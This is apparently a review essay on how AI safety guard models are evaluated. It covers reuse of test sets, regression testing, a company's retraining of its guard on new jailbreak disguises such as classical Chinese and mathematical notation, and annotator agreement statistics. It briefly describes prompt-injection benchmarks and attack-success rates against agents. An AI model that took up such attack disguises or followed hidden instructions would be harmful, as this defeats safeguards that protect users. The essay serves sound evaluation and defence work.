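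Earlier reviews disagreed. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, compared studies of three of the tools and found that scores correlated with reoffending at an average of 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. The difference remained when they excluded the first validation study of each tool. The designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the data with unpublished studies added, and reported similar results for designers' and independent studies. Singh and colleagues object that the reanalysis did not test the difference statistically.

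A later review found an even larger gap for the PHQ-9, a questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression. Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, compared studies with ties to the questionnaire's developers, or to the drug company that funded its development, with independent ones. Under one scoring method, the diagnostic odds ratio was 64.40 in the seven studies with ties and 15.05 in the 20 without. Under another, it was 49.31 and 24.96. But the two groups also differed in quality and other respects, and Manea and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of researcher allegiance.

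Some fields have no independent tests to compare with the developers' own. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, counted 486 models, including 106 tests of existing models on outside data. The investigators who ran each test had also developed the model, so the review found no independent validation.

The medical evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that developers' own tests overstate how well their systems perform, even when the cases are new. It doesn't show how large the effect is for AI guards, or whether blind spots or publication habits cause it.

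### What unused tests cost

People who insist on unused tests can accept tuning on a development set. If the engineers tune only on that set, a release needs one new test of 738 prompts, rather than one after every edit.

Even so, repeated testing requires a lot of new data. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) point out in *The Generic Holdout* that an ordinary held-out test is valid only once, and that collecting more data after each use is impractical where data are expensive. A company that releases a new guard every month will let each result influence the next release. To be 95 percent confident that all twelve of a year's scores are within 5 percentage points of the truth, it needs 1,235 new prompts each month, or 14,820 a year. These numbers are for overall accuracy. Estimating the false negative rate equally well would take the same number of harmful prompts, and AgentTrust's larger benchmark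 contains only 344 dangerous calls.

Developers can recover some of the expense of a test by adding it to their development set once it has served its purpose, as Hubis and colleagues suggest. Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm that allows limited reuse of a holdout by revealing little about it. Outside authors make a test more independent, but they have blind spots too, and they may misjudge what people will send.

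A score can also be accurate without the guarantee. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews reasons why reusing a test may do less harm than worst-case theory allows, including replications of image benchmarks in which most improvements carried over to new images. A team's improvements may well carry over to new scenarios even after a hundred rounds of tuning, but the team can only check this with scenarios that haven't influenced the system.

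## The case for tuning against known failures

A developer who learns that a guard lets through a dangerous request can't responsibly leave the fault in place just to keep a test independent of tuning. People who defend tuning on known failures start from this duty, and they see a guard that isn't updated as a risk. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes new attacks appearing within days, while Sangfor, the security company whose guard the paper covers, used to need up to a couple of weeks to deal with each one. Defenders of tuning also consider the scenarios that exposed a fault among the most useful a team has, and think the team should rerun them after every change.

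Software engineers call this regression testing, where a regression is an old fault that comes back. If the household engineers retrain their guard every month and one of the twelve crime-novel prompts gets through again, they know they have lost the fix.

Running old and new versions on the same prompts also makes small changes easier to see. Suppose each version is right on 90 percent of prompts, and the two are both right or both wrong on 98 percent. If the engineers test them on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 points from chance alone. If both versions get the same 1,000 prompts, only the prompts that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.45 points.

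Defenders of tuning also argue that reusing a test has done less damage in practice than it could in theory. Most of their evidence comes from image recognition and machine learning competitions.

### What happened when researchers checked well-used tests

For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and had often chosen settings by the test score itself. If this had inflated the scores, classifiers should do worse on new pictures of the same kind, and the most recent ones should lose the most because they came after the most tuning. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures, producing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

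Every classifier did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers tended to lose less. The best one on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much weaker one fell from 88.5 to 77.5. Each point of improvement on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If the improvements had come from fitting the old images, each point should have gone with less than one point on the new ones.

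Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this on ImageNet, they built three correctly labelled versions of the new test, which differed in the share of crowd workers who had recognised the named object in each image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images workers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original's mix of recognition rates. The choice of images alone could therefore change average accuracy by about 14 points. The experiment could not exclude a form of overfitting in which reusing the original test inflates every classifier's score on it by about the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

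Kaggle competitions offer a way to look for such a constant loss. Kaggle normally splits a test at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see at the end. Both parts contain the same kind of item, so a consistent gap between the scores would suggest tuning to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

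The Kaggle analysis focused on the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was under 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The largest competition, with 35,247 submissions, showed little sign of inflated public scores even among the top tenth. In another of the four largest, the top tenth's public scores were too high, but only by about a point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both the image results and the Kaggle results as evidence that overfitting from reuse was a smaller problem than expected.

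Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One didn't split its test at random, three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and one drew about 4,000 items from brain recordings of only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, and they suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against it.

Deliberate tuning can still backfire. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also shows competitions in which public and private scores diverged.

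### Why similar versions leave less room for luck

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer an explanation for the small effect. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62 percent.

Picking the best of several versions exploits only the luck they don't share, which a simple formula can estimate. Suppose *T* versions have the same true accuracy, and any two are both right or both wrong on a share *s* of prompts. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best score on *n* prompts exceeds the true accuracy by an average of about

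*z* × √((1 − *s*) / (2*n*))

Here *z* is the average highest value among *T* independent draws from a standard bell curve, or about 2.5 for 100 versions. The earlier example had 100 versions with 90 percent accuracy and a test of 300 prompts. If the versions' errors are independent, *s* is 0.82 and the best score is about 4.3 points too high. The excess falls to 2.3 points if *s* is 0.95 and to 1.4 points if *s* is 0.98. The ImageNet figures imply an excess more than a third smaller than independent errors would produce.

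Similarity also increases the number of versions that one test can reliably evaluate. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could be used to measure about 257,000 classifiers fixed in advance, with 95 percent confidence that every score is accurate to within one percentage point. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. They also found high similarity in an automated search, where earlier results guide later candidates. Among twenty randomly chosen candidates, pairs were both right or both wrong on an average of 97.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images. It remains an open question whether models are as similar outside image classification.

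The formula covers choosing between versions by their scores, not repairs made after reading the failures. After the crime-novel rule is added, the household guard may agree with its old version on 99 percent of future prompts, but that doesn't limit how much it can improve on the twelve prompts that led to the rule.

### A production guard retrained on its failures

Sangfor has automated much of this repair work. When its security staff confirm a new threat, they write a description and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to generate about 4,000 training items, half of them harmful and half benign. If the threat is a new disguise, such as writing requests in classical Chinese, the models work out how it works and apply it to ordinary harmful and harmless requests. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, the benign items cover the same topic, so the guard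 can't succeed by blocking every mention of it.

The system keeps every item that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and some easier ones. It then trains a new guard on everything it has kept from this and earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff handled the other one, which involved attacks in a language with little training data.

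For the main tests, Sangfor draws prompts from real customer traffic, excluding the examples that started the round. This keeps examples that guided the training data out of the test. It doesn't by itself remove other prompts from the same attacker or template, which may closely resemble the excluded examples.

The table shows F1 scores for six of the threats, in the order Sangfor trained on them. An F1 score combines missed harms and false alarms into one figure out of 100.

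| Threat | Original guard | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
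| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The fixes lasted, which is what a regression test is meant to show. But training on one threat usually helped much less with the next one. Three rounds of training on other threats raised the gambling score by less than 8 points, while one round on gambling raised it by almost 39. A customer who saw only the high scores on familiar threats would have a poor idea of how the guard handles a new one.

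The test results also seem to have influenced the system. In two rounds, the score on the new threat was below the 95 required for release, so the system added a repair stage, and the paper appears to report the final scores on the same test sets. Strictly speaking, this makes them development sets. Still, a few such decisions give the system little information about a test with nearly 2,000 prompts, and they can't explain a jump from 25 to 99.

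One repair had a more worrying side effect. The role-play score rose from 93.5 to 98.4, but the score on requests in mathematical notation, which Sangfor had not yet used in training, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This single case may not be typical, but a regression test could not have caught the loss because it contains only threats the company already knows.

Sangfor also tested the guard on its own reproductions of two published attacks and on released data from a third, none of which it had used in training. The final version's F1 scores ranged from 92.4 to 97.1. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score, and an F1 of 92.4 means the guard missed about 14 percent of the attacks. The training clearly helped with attacks from outside Sangfor's own traffic, but the miss rate is less reassuring than the F1 score.

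### Tuning every competitor on the same task

Tuning causes a different problem when developers compare systems, because some systems will have had more preparation for the test than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a test's tasks to train a model, for instance by including similar questions in its training data. They don't regard this as malpractice, unlike training on the test items themselves. To make comparisons fairer, they propose training every model on the same task data before testing it.

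Tuning models equally before comparing them can change the conclusion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress of newer language models on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, came from better preparation for the task. Newer models seem to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but after equal tuning, both follow the same trend.

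Equal tuning can also make rankings more consistent. Zhang (2026) reports that, across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, rankings without extra tuning had an average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement, of 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that tuning first brought near-perfect agreement even within model families whose rankings had strongly disagreed. They recommend it as standard in benchmarking, but accept that testing models as they are is still useful for judging performance in deployment.

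In the AgentTrust comparison, equal tuning would mean giving DeepSeek-V3 labelled examples of the author's conventions, taken from scenarios outside the test. The result would help a company choose which system to adapt for its own use. A company that plans to install a guard without adapting it needs results for the guard as supplied.

### How much carries over to safety tests

Safety tests are often far smaller than the tests in these studies. AgentTrust's benchmarks have 300 and 630 scenarios, and Sangfor's smallest test set has 128 harmful and 56 benign prompts. These are closer in size to some of the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside than to the ones that support their conclusion. If any two of 100 versions are both right or both wrong on 95 percent of items, choosing the version with the best score inflates that score by about 0.4 percentage points on a test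 of 10,000 items. On 100 harmful prompts, choosing this way makes the false negative rate look about 4 points too low.

Secrecy and restricted feedback don't fully compensate for a small test. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method for protecting leaderboards, can allow severe overfitting when the test is small.

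Safety labels are also more open to dispute than image labels. Some ImageNet categories lack exact definitions, but people can usually agree more easily on whether a photograph shows a car than on whether a question about medicine doses is harmful. Where people disagree, a guard can score higher by matching the test author's judgement, as AgentTrust may have done.

How people use the tests may matter even more. Most researchers who tuned classifiers on ImageNet had not compiled it. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of classifiers to fit the peculiarities of a test. Someone who reads each of a guard's failures and writes a rule for it is not restricted in this way. The image and Kaggle results therefore support retraining on separate data and looking only at overall scores more than they support patching a guard scenario by scenario.

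A regression test remains valid in either case, and rankings can too if the competing systems had similar access to the test. That was true of the image classifiers but not of AgentTrust and DeepSeek-V3, so this argument does not support AgentTrust's lead.

Absolute failure rates are much less dependable than rankings. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still ranked first on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, even though reuse of the original test set probably didn't cause the increase. A similar change in a guard's false negative rate would nearly triple the number of attacks that get through.

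## The case that unreliable labels matter more than reused scenarios

People who hold the third view think errors in the answer key are a larger problem than reused scenarios. Critics and defenders of reused tests both assume the key is correct. A guard's score is the share of scenarios on which its verdict matches a label chosen by a person or a model. If the household engineers open a sealed test once and their guard scores 90 percent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this figure is likely to be from the guard's long-run agreement with their labeller. That limit doesn't account for the labeller's mistakes, so the guard may be right more or less often than its score suggests.

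A few random mistakes in the key can badly distort a false negative rate. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 prompts in the sealed test are truly harmful, and that the labeller mislabels 5 percent of the harmful prompts and 5 percent of the safe ones. The key then marks 57 of the harmful prompts and 47 of the 940 safe ones as harmful. A perfect guard would let those 47 through, so the engineers would record a false negative rate of 47 in 104, or 45 percent.

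Changing the labeller can also change which system looks safest. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) gave three Arabic language models 8,270 harmful prompts, each in formal Arabic and five regional varieties. Guard models then labelled the replies, and the table shows the share that each guard labelled unsafe. For Qwen3Guard, this includes replies it labelled controversial.

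| Labeller | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Karnak 1 is the least safe of the three according to Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, but the safest according to PolyGuard. Changing the labeller reversed the ranking here, whereas years of reusing the same test data barely changed the ranking of image classifiers.

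Human labels for 1,440 of the replies show that Qwen3Guard was much more accurate than PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on 84.7 percent of these replies and PolyGuard on 59.0 percent, while labelling every reply safe would have matched on 57.6 percent. PolyGuard caught only 6.7 percent of the replies that humans judged unsafe. The example is extreme, since few people would choose PolyGuard to label Arabic after seeing these figures. But the researchers could only discover how unreliable it was by collecting human labels, and those labels need checking too.

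### How to produce labels that others can rely on

Sound annotation starts with a written rubric that tells annotators what counts as harmful and how to decide borderline cases. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ordinary tasks whose files or messages contained hostile instructions. Under its rubric, an agent counts as having noticed the attack only if it explicitly says that some particular content is suspicious. Avoiding the attack without comment or adding a general disclaimer isn't enough. Without such a rule, two careful annotators could disagree about every agent that said nothing about the attack.

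A pilot shows whether annotators understand the rubric in the same way. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that checks a model's reasoning about images as well as its answers. Three experts first labelled 50 samples separately, then discussed their differences and refined the criteria until they agreed. A team should leave its pilot items out of any agreement figure it publishes, because the annotators have already settled those cases together.

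At least two people should label every scenario in the main set without seeing each other's labels, the verdict of the system under test, or a label suggested by another model. An annotator who knows that the guard blocked a question about bleach may look for a reason to call it harmful, and the answer key will then favour the guard. Bai and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge all their results, and checked it against people who judged a sample without seeing the model's judgements.

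The team should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the disputed cases. Discussion can bring agreement close to 100 percent however unclear the rubric is, so agreement measured afterward is a poor guide to how hard the labels were to assign. Adjudication comes after the calculation, with a third annotator or a vote settling each dispute. If the team publishes the original labels alongside the final ones, outsiders can see which answers were contested.

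### Measures of agreement

Cohen's kappa, the measure used in the discussion of AgentTrust's labels, is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of items on which two annotators agree and *c* is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If one annotator calls a share *a* of the items harmful and the other calls a share *b* harmful, *c* is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

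Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labels per item. For each item, one calculates the share of label pairs that match. If two of three annotators say "harmful" and the third says "safe", one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores one third. The average over all items is *p*. To get *c*, one squares each category's share of all the labels and adds the results. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

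Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed within items, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Alpha works even when some annotators skipped some items. It can also give large disagreements more weight than small ones. On a five-level risk scale from none to critical, one common version squares the number of levels between two labels, so a disagreement between high and critical counts as 1 and one between none and critical counts as 16.

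### Why 92 percent agreement can be good or poor

Suppose two annotators label 200 prompts and disagree on 16, and each annotator alone labels eight of those 16 "harmful." Their raw agreement is 92 percent. The table shows kappa if each annotator calls 6 percent of the 200 prompts harmful, and if each calls half of them harmful.

| | 6% labelled harmful | 50% labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 4 | 92 |
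| Only one says harmful | 16 | 16 |
| Both say safe | 180 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When nearly everything is safe, two people who label carelessly will still agree most of the time, so 92 percent agreement is only slightly better than chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect.

The low kappa points to a real weakness in a safety test, although some researchers regard it as an artefact of lopsided data. A false negative rate depends only on the harmful prompts, and in the first column the annotators agree on 4 of the 20 prompts that either of them called harmful, compared with 92 of 108 in the second.

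Two other measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, hide this weakness. PABAK assumes that each label is equally likely by chance, so with two labels it equals 2*p* − 1, which is 0.84 in both columns. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share labelled harmful. It is 0.91 in the first column and 0.84 in the second, so it is higher where the annotators can't agree on the harmful prompts. If a team publishes the counts, readers can calculate any of these measures.

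### What agreement figures in recent papers measure

The next table compares figures from four papers. All the kappas are Cohen's except the one from Xiang and colleagues, which is Fleiss'.

| Paper | Question | Whose labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Is the reply safe? | Two annotators | 85.8% | 0.71 |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Which variety of Arabic is the reply in? | Two annotators | 98.1% | 0.42 |
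| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Is the proposed harm category right? | Two annotators | 94.2% | 0.84 |
| Xiang and colleagues | How harmful is the exchange? | Three annotators | Not given | 0.74 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Which of four actions is right? | Two annotators | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| Bai and colleagues | Did the agent notice the attack? | Model judge and final human labels | 85.7% | 0.69 |

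The highest raw agreement in the table, 98.1 percent, is on which variety of Arabic each reply used, not on harm. Almost every reply was in formal Arabic, whichever variety the prompt used. Only 22 of the 1,440 replies were labelled regional in the final data, and the annotators disagreed on 27. They may have been excellent at recognising formal Arabic, but the kappa of 0.42 gives little reason to trust their labels for the few regional replies.

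The safety kappa of 0.71 also depends on the share of unsafe replies in the sample. Abdelnasser and colleagues deliberately chose about half the sample from replies that at least one guard had flagged, and 42 percent of the whole sample turned out to be unsafe. This was sensible, because a random sample would have contained too few unsafe replies to test the guards on. But if each annotator errs independently and equally often on safe and unsafe replies, the same raw agreement on a set with 10 percent unsafe replies would give a kappa of about 0.48. A random sample might also contain fewer borderline cases, which would raise raw agreement. Comparing kappas between papers is therefore risky without knowing how each team chose its items.

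Each prompt came with a proposed harm category, which the annotators only had to accept or reject. Two people shown "fraud" beside a request for a forged prescription might both accept it, even if one of them would have chosen a drug-related category unprompted. The kappa of 0.84 for harm categories therefore shows that annotators tend to accept the same suggestions, but not that they would choose the same categories on their own, which is harder. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

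Their two annotators both labelled a random sample of 500 prompts, and one or the other labelled the remaining 10,254 alone. They disagreed on whether a prompt was harmful for 5.6 percent of the sample. At that rate, a second annotator would have given a different answer on about 570 of the other prompts, and nobody knows which ones. The sample was a reasonable compromise, since labelling everything twice would have nearly doubled the work, but it only measures how unreliable the other labels are and doesn't make them more reliable.

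The reported kappa is harder to interpret for the guard that checks reasoning about images. Xiang and colleagues calculated it on items with "conflicting initial votes", split 1:1:1 between safe, potentially harmful and harmful. These must be the votes of the three models that labelled the data first, because if they were the experts' own votes, no two labels would match on any item and Fleiss' kappa would be −0.5. So the experts reached a kappa of 0.74 on items where all three models had disagreed, which is a good result for such difficult material.

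The paper reports the kappa after describing the pilot and its discussions, but doesn't say whether the experts had also discussed these items. They can't have settled every label by consensus, since kappa would then be 1. They most likely labeled the items separately after learning to judge alike, though they may have discussed some of them. The paper also doesn't give the number of items, so readers can't tell how precise the kappa is.

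The experts had a smaller role in the rest of the dataset. Models labeled 9,575 of the 9,862 training items. For the 2,000 test items, the experts audited provisional labels set by the models' majority vote. An expert who starts from a provisional label may let a doubtful one stand. Xiang and colleagues report that the majority vote matched expert labels on 95 percent of a sample of 150 test items. If those expert labels came from the audit, part of this agreement shows only that the experts left the models' labels unchanged.

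The table's figures for *Guarding with Judgment* measure human agreement on the first labels, which two people from a pool of five gave independently. A model assessed the same cases only afterwards, and the team reopened any where it disagreed with the humans or the humans disagreed with each other. For each reopened case, a lead adjudicator and another model proposed answers. Three annotators who had not been involved then voted on the proposals without knowing who had made them.

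The anonymous vote makes it harder for annotators to defer to a senior colleague or to a model. But when the two humans agreed, the team looked at the case again only if the model disagreed, so any mistake that the humans and the model shared stayed in the key. A guard with the same tendencies as that model would be marked correct for repeating the mistake. The team could estimate how many such mistakes remain by rechecking a random sample of the cases on which the humans and the model agreed.

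Bai and colleagues took more care over blinding, but they don't report how often their two annotators agreed with each other. The annotators labelled 300 records of agents at work, and a third settled their disputes. The reported kappa of 0.69 compares the judge, GPT-5.4, with the settled labels. The judge mismatched those labels on 14 percent of the records, which is hard to interpret without the annotators' own rate of disagreement. If they also disagreed on about 14 percent, the judge may be as reliable as a person. If they disagreed on only 3 percent, most of the mismatches are probably the judge's mistakes.

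For questions with a visible answer, Bai and colleagues wrote a check for each case instead of using human labels. To decide whether an attack had worked, for example, they checked whether a password had ended up in a configuration file. The judge agreed with these checks on 89.7 percent of 360 records, with a kappa of 0.77. Such a check gives the same result every time, but it still depends on its author's idea of what counts as harm.

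Errors of this size matter more when the measured attack success rate is low. A judge that mistook 10 percent of failed attacks for successes would give a 10 percent success rate even if the agent had resisted every attack. The lowest rate in the benchmark is 12.6 percent, for GLM-5.2 running in the agent software Nanobot, so judging errors could account for much of it. They are much less likely to explain the same model's 54.7 percent rate in another program, OpenClaw.

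### What high agreement cannot show

When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Abdelnasser and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 204 of 1,440 replies, so their average error rate was at least 7.1 percent. The disagreements don't set an upper limit, because annotators can also agree on a wrong answer: two annotators could agree on every item and be wrong about a third of them.

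The household engineers could easily produce such a result. Their rubric treats all questions about medicine doses as safe. Two new colleagues who study the rubric, complete a pilot and label the test independently will both mark a request for a lethal dose as safe. Their kappa could be 1. The pilot may make the labels worse, because a newcomer who first labelled such a request harmful would learn from the discussion that the team considers this a mistake.

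Guard models can share errors. On the replies that humans judged unsafe, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4 percent and PolyGuard 6.7 percent. Even if they never caught the same reply, both missed at least 69.9 percent of them. When Abdelnasser and colleagues took a majority vote of these two and Qwen3Guard, the vote caught 28.5 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for Qwen3Guard alone, because the two weaker guards could outvote the better one. Some of the missed replies may have been borderline cases that the weaker guards' definitions of harm don't cover, but adding two guards that missed many of the same replies still made the labels worse.

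A team can look for shared errors by asking outsiders to label a sample. If the engineers agree with one another on 95 percent of prompts but with a group of pharmacists on only 80 percent, their internal agreement partly reflects shared training. The pharmacists may be wrong about some prompts, but they would probably notice a lethal dose that two of the engineers' colleagues would miss.

Adjudication also roughly limits how finely a test can distinguish between good systems. If the third annotator sides with one of the first two in each of the 204 disputes, the average annotator matches the final key on about 93 percent of the replies. A guard that scored 97 percent would match the key better than the people who made it. That could be a sign, as it could for AgentTrust, that the guard has learned someone's personal preferences.

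### Why better labels don't replace new scenarios

People who worry more about reuse can accept all of this and reply that wrong labels and reused scenarios are separate faults. If the engineers have patched the guard against their 1,000-prompt test, the score won't predict how well it handles new prompts, even after every label is corrected. Writing new prompts but keeping the old rubric would still leave the labels wrong about medicine doses.

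Label errors can also do less damage to comparisons than to absolute scores. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a guard with true accuracy *a* will score about *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). With 10 percent of the labels wrong, guards with true accuracies of 90 and 85 percent will score 82 and 78 percent. The lead shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better guard still comes first. It might not if one guard shares the labeller's mistakes, which may well happen when the same team trained the guard and labelled the data.

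Whether unreliable labels or reused scenarios distort a score more depends on how the developers used the test. Choosing the best of twenty versions inflated the household guard's score by only about two points, so an annotator error rate of 7 percent could easily matter more. But when developers patch a guard failure by failure, reuse can inflate the score by much more than that. AgentTrust combines this kind of patching with a single labeller, so better labels alone would not make its scores a reliable forecast of how it handles new scenarios.

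Unreliable labels and reused scenarios also make each other harder to find. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect guard scores 95 percent. Developers who keep tuning against the test may teach their guard the wrong answers too, and its score can then rise towards 100 percent as the guard gets worse. Examining only the guard's failures, as AgentTrust did, will then miss the wrong labels, because the guard now agrees with them.

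A team can deal with both faults with a modest amount of work. At two minutes per prompt, one person can label a fresh test of 738 prompts, enough to measure overall accuracy to within 5 points, in about 25 hours. A second annotator adds another 25 hours. If the two disagree as often as Abdelnasser and colleagues' annotators did, a third will need about three and a half hours to settle the roughly 105 disputes at the same speed.

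## When harm categories overlap or lack clear borders

An annotator can only mislabel a scenario if it has a right label, which is less certain when the harm taxonomy (the list annotators choose from) contains several categories or severity levels. Suppose someone asks the household assistant to write a text message that appears to come from a neighbour's bank and asks for her account number. One annotator labels the request "privacy" and "fraud", and another labels it only "fraud". Unless the policy says whether to choose every applicable category or just the main one, neither has clearly made a mistake.

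Some scenarios also leave out facts that the label depends on. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what the speaker intends, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A worried parent and a poisoner could use the same words to ask how many painkillers are dangerous. A better definition of harm wouldn't help annotators work out which of them is asking, though a policy can specify what to assume when they don't know.

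### Mistakes, unclear policies and different values

The remedy for a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policies and differences in values. They looked for examples in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a language model.

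Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead fitted each annotator's labels with a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". They also fitted rules to safety experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the annotator's set.

The annotators were supposed to judge only the model's replies, but some regularly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model had responded safely. Clearer instructions should fix this mistake.

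Other annotators marked replies unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy had no rule on whether changing the subject was good enough. More training for the annotators won't help until somebody decides what the policy requires.

To find differences in values, the researchers compared groups of annotators. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model later replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. This example is less convincing than the others because the model had again changed the subject, and a clearer policy might have led the two groups to agree. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and differing values are hard to separate, since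 clarifying a policy often requires choosing between values. They also acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

A majority vote treats all these disagreements alike. It can correct an occasional mistake, but when panel members disagree over values, the result depends on who is on the panel. Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, every pair of models gave different labels to 10 to 20 percent of them.

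### How the scoring rule changes the result

When annotators can choose several categories, measuring their agreement requires a rule for scoring partial matches. Exact match gives 1 if both annotators chose the same set of categories and 0 otherwise. Jaccard overlap divides the number of categories that both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. A harmful-or-not comparison gives 1 if both chose at least one category or both chose none, and 0 otherwise. A fourth rule treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision. The table applies these rules to four requests, using a taxonomy with ten categories.

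| Annotator A | Annotator B | Exact match | Overlap | Harmful or not | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, fraud | Fraud | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | Fraud | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fraud | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The same labels give 25 percent agreement under one rule and 90 percent under another. The best rule depends on what the system does with the label. If the household guard blocks every harmful request the same way, the harmful-or-not comparison is enough. If it answers requests about self-harm with a helpline number, the category matters too. Exact match lowers the scores of guards that name extra categories, as PolyGuard tends to do.

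Merging severity levels can raise raw agreement but never lower it, because labels that matched before still match afterwards. AgentTrust scored much higher on verdicts than on risk levels partly because high and critical risks both lead to a block. Merging those levels is reasonable when the guard would respond to both in the same way, but the higher score isn't evidence that the guard can judge severity.

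When there is a middle level between safe and unsafe, it matters which of the two it is merged into. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", but most benchmarks have only two labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests the guard with "controversial" counted as safe and with it counted as unsafe. The table shows F1 scores for the largest version on English prompts.

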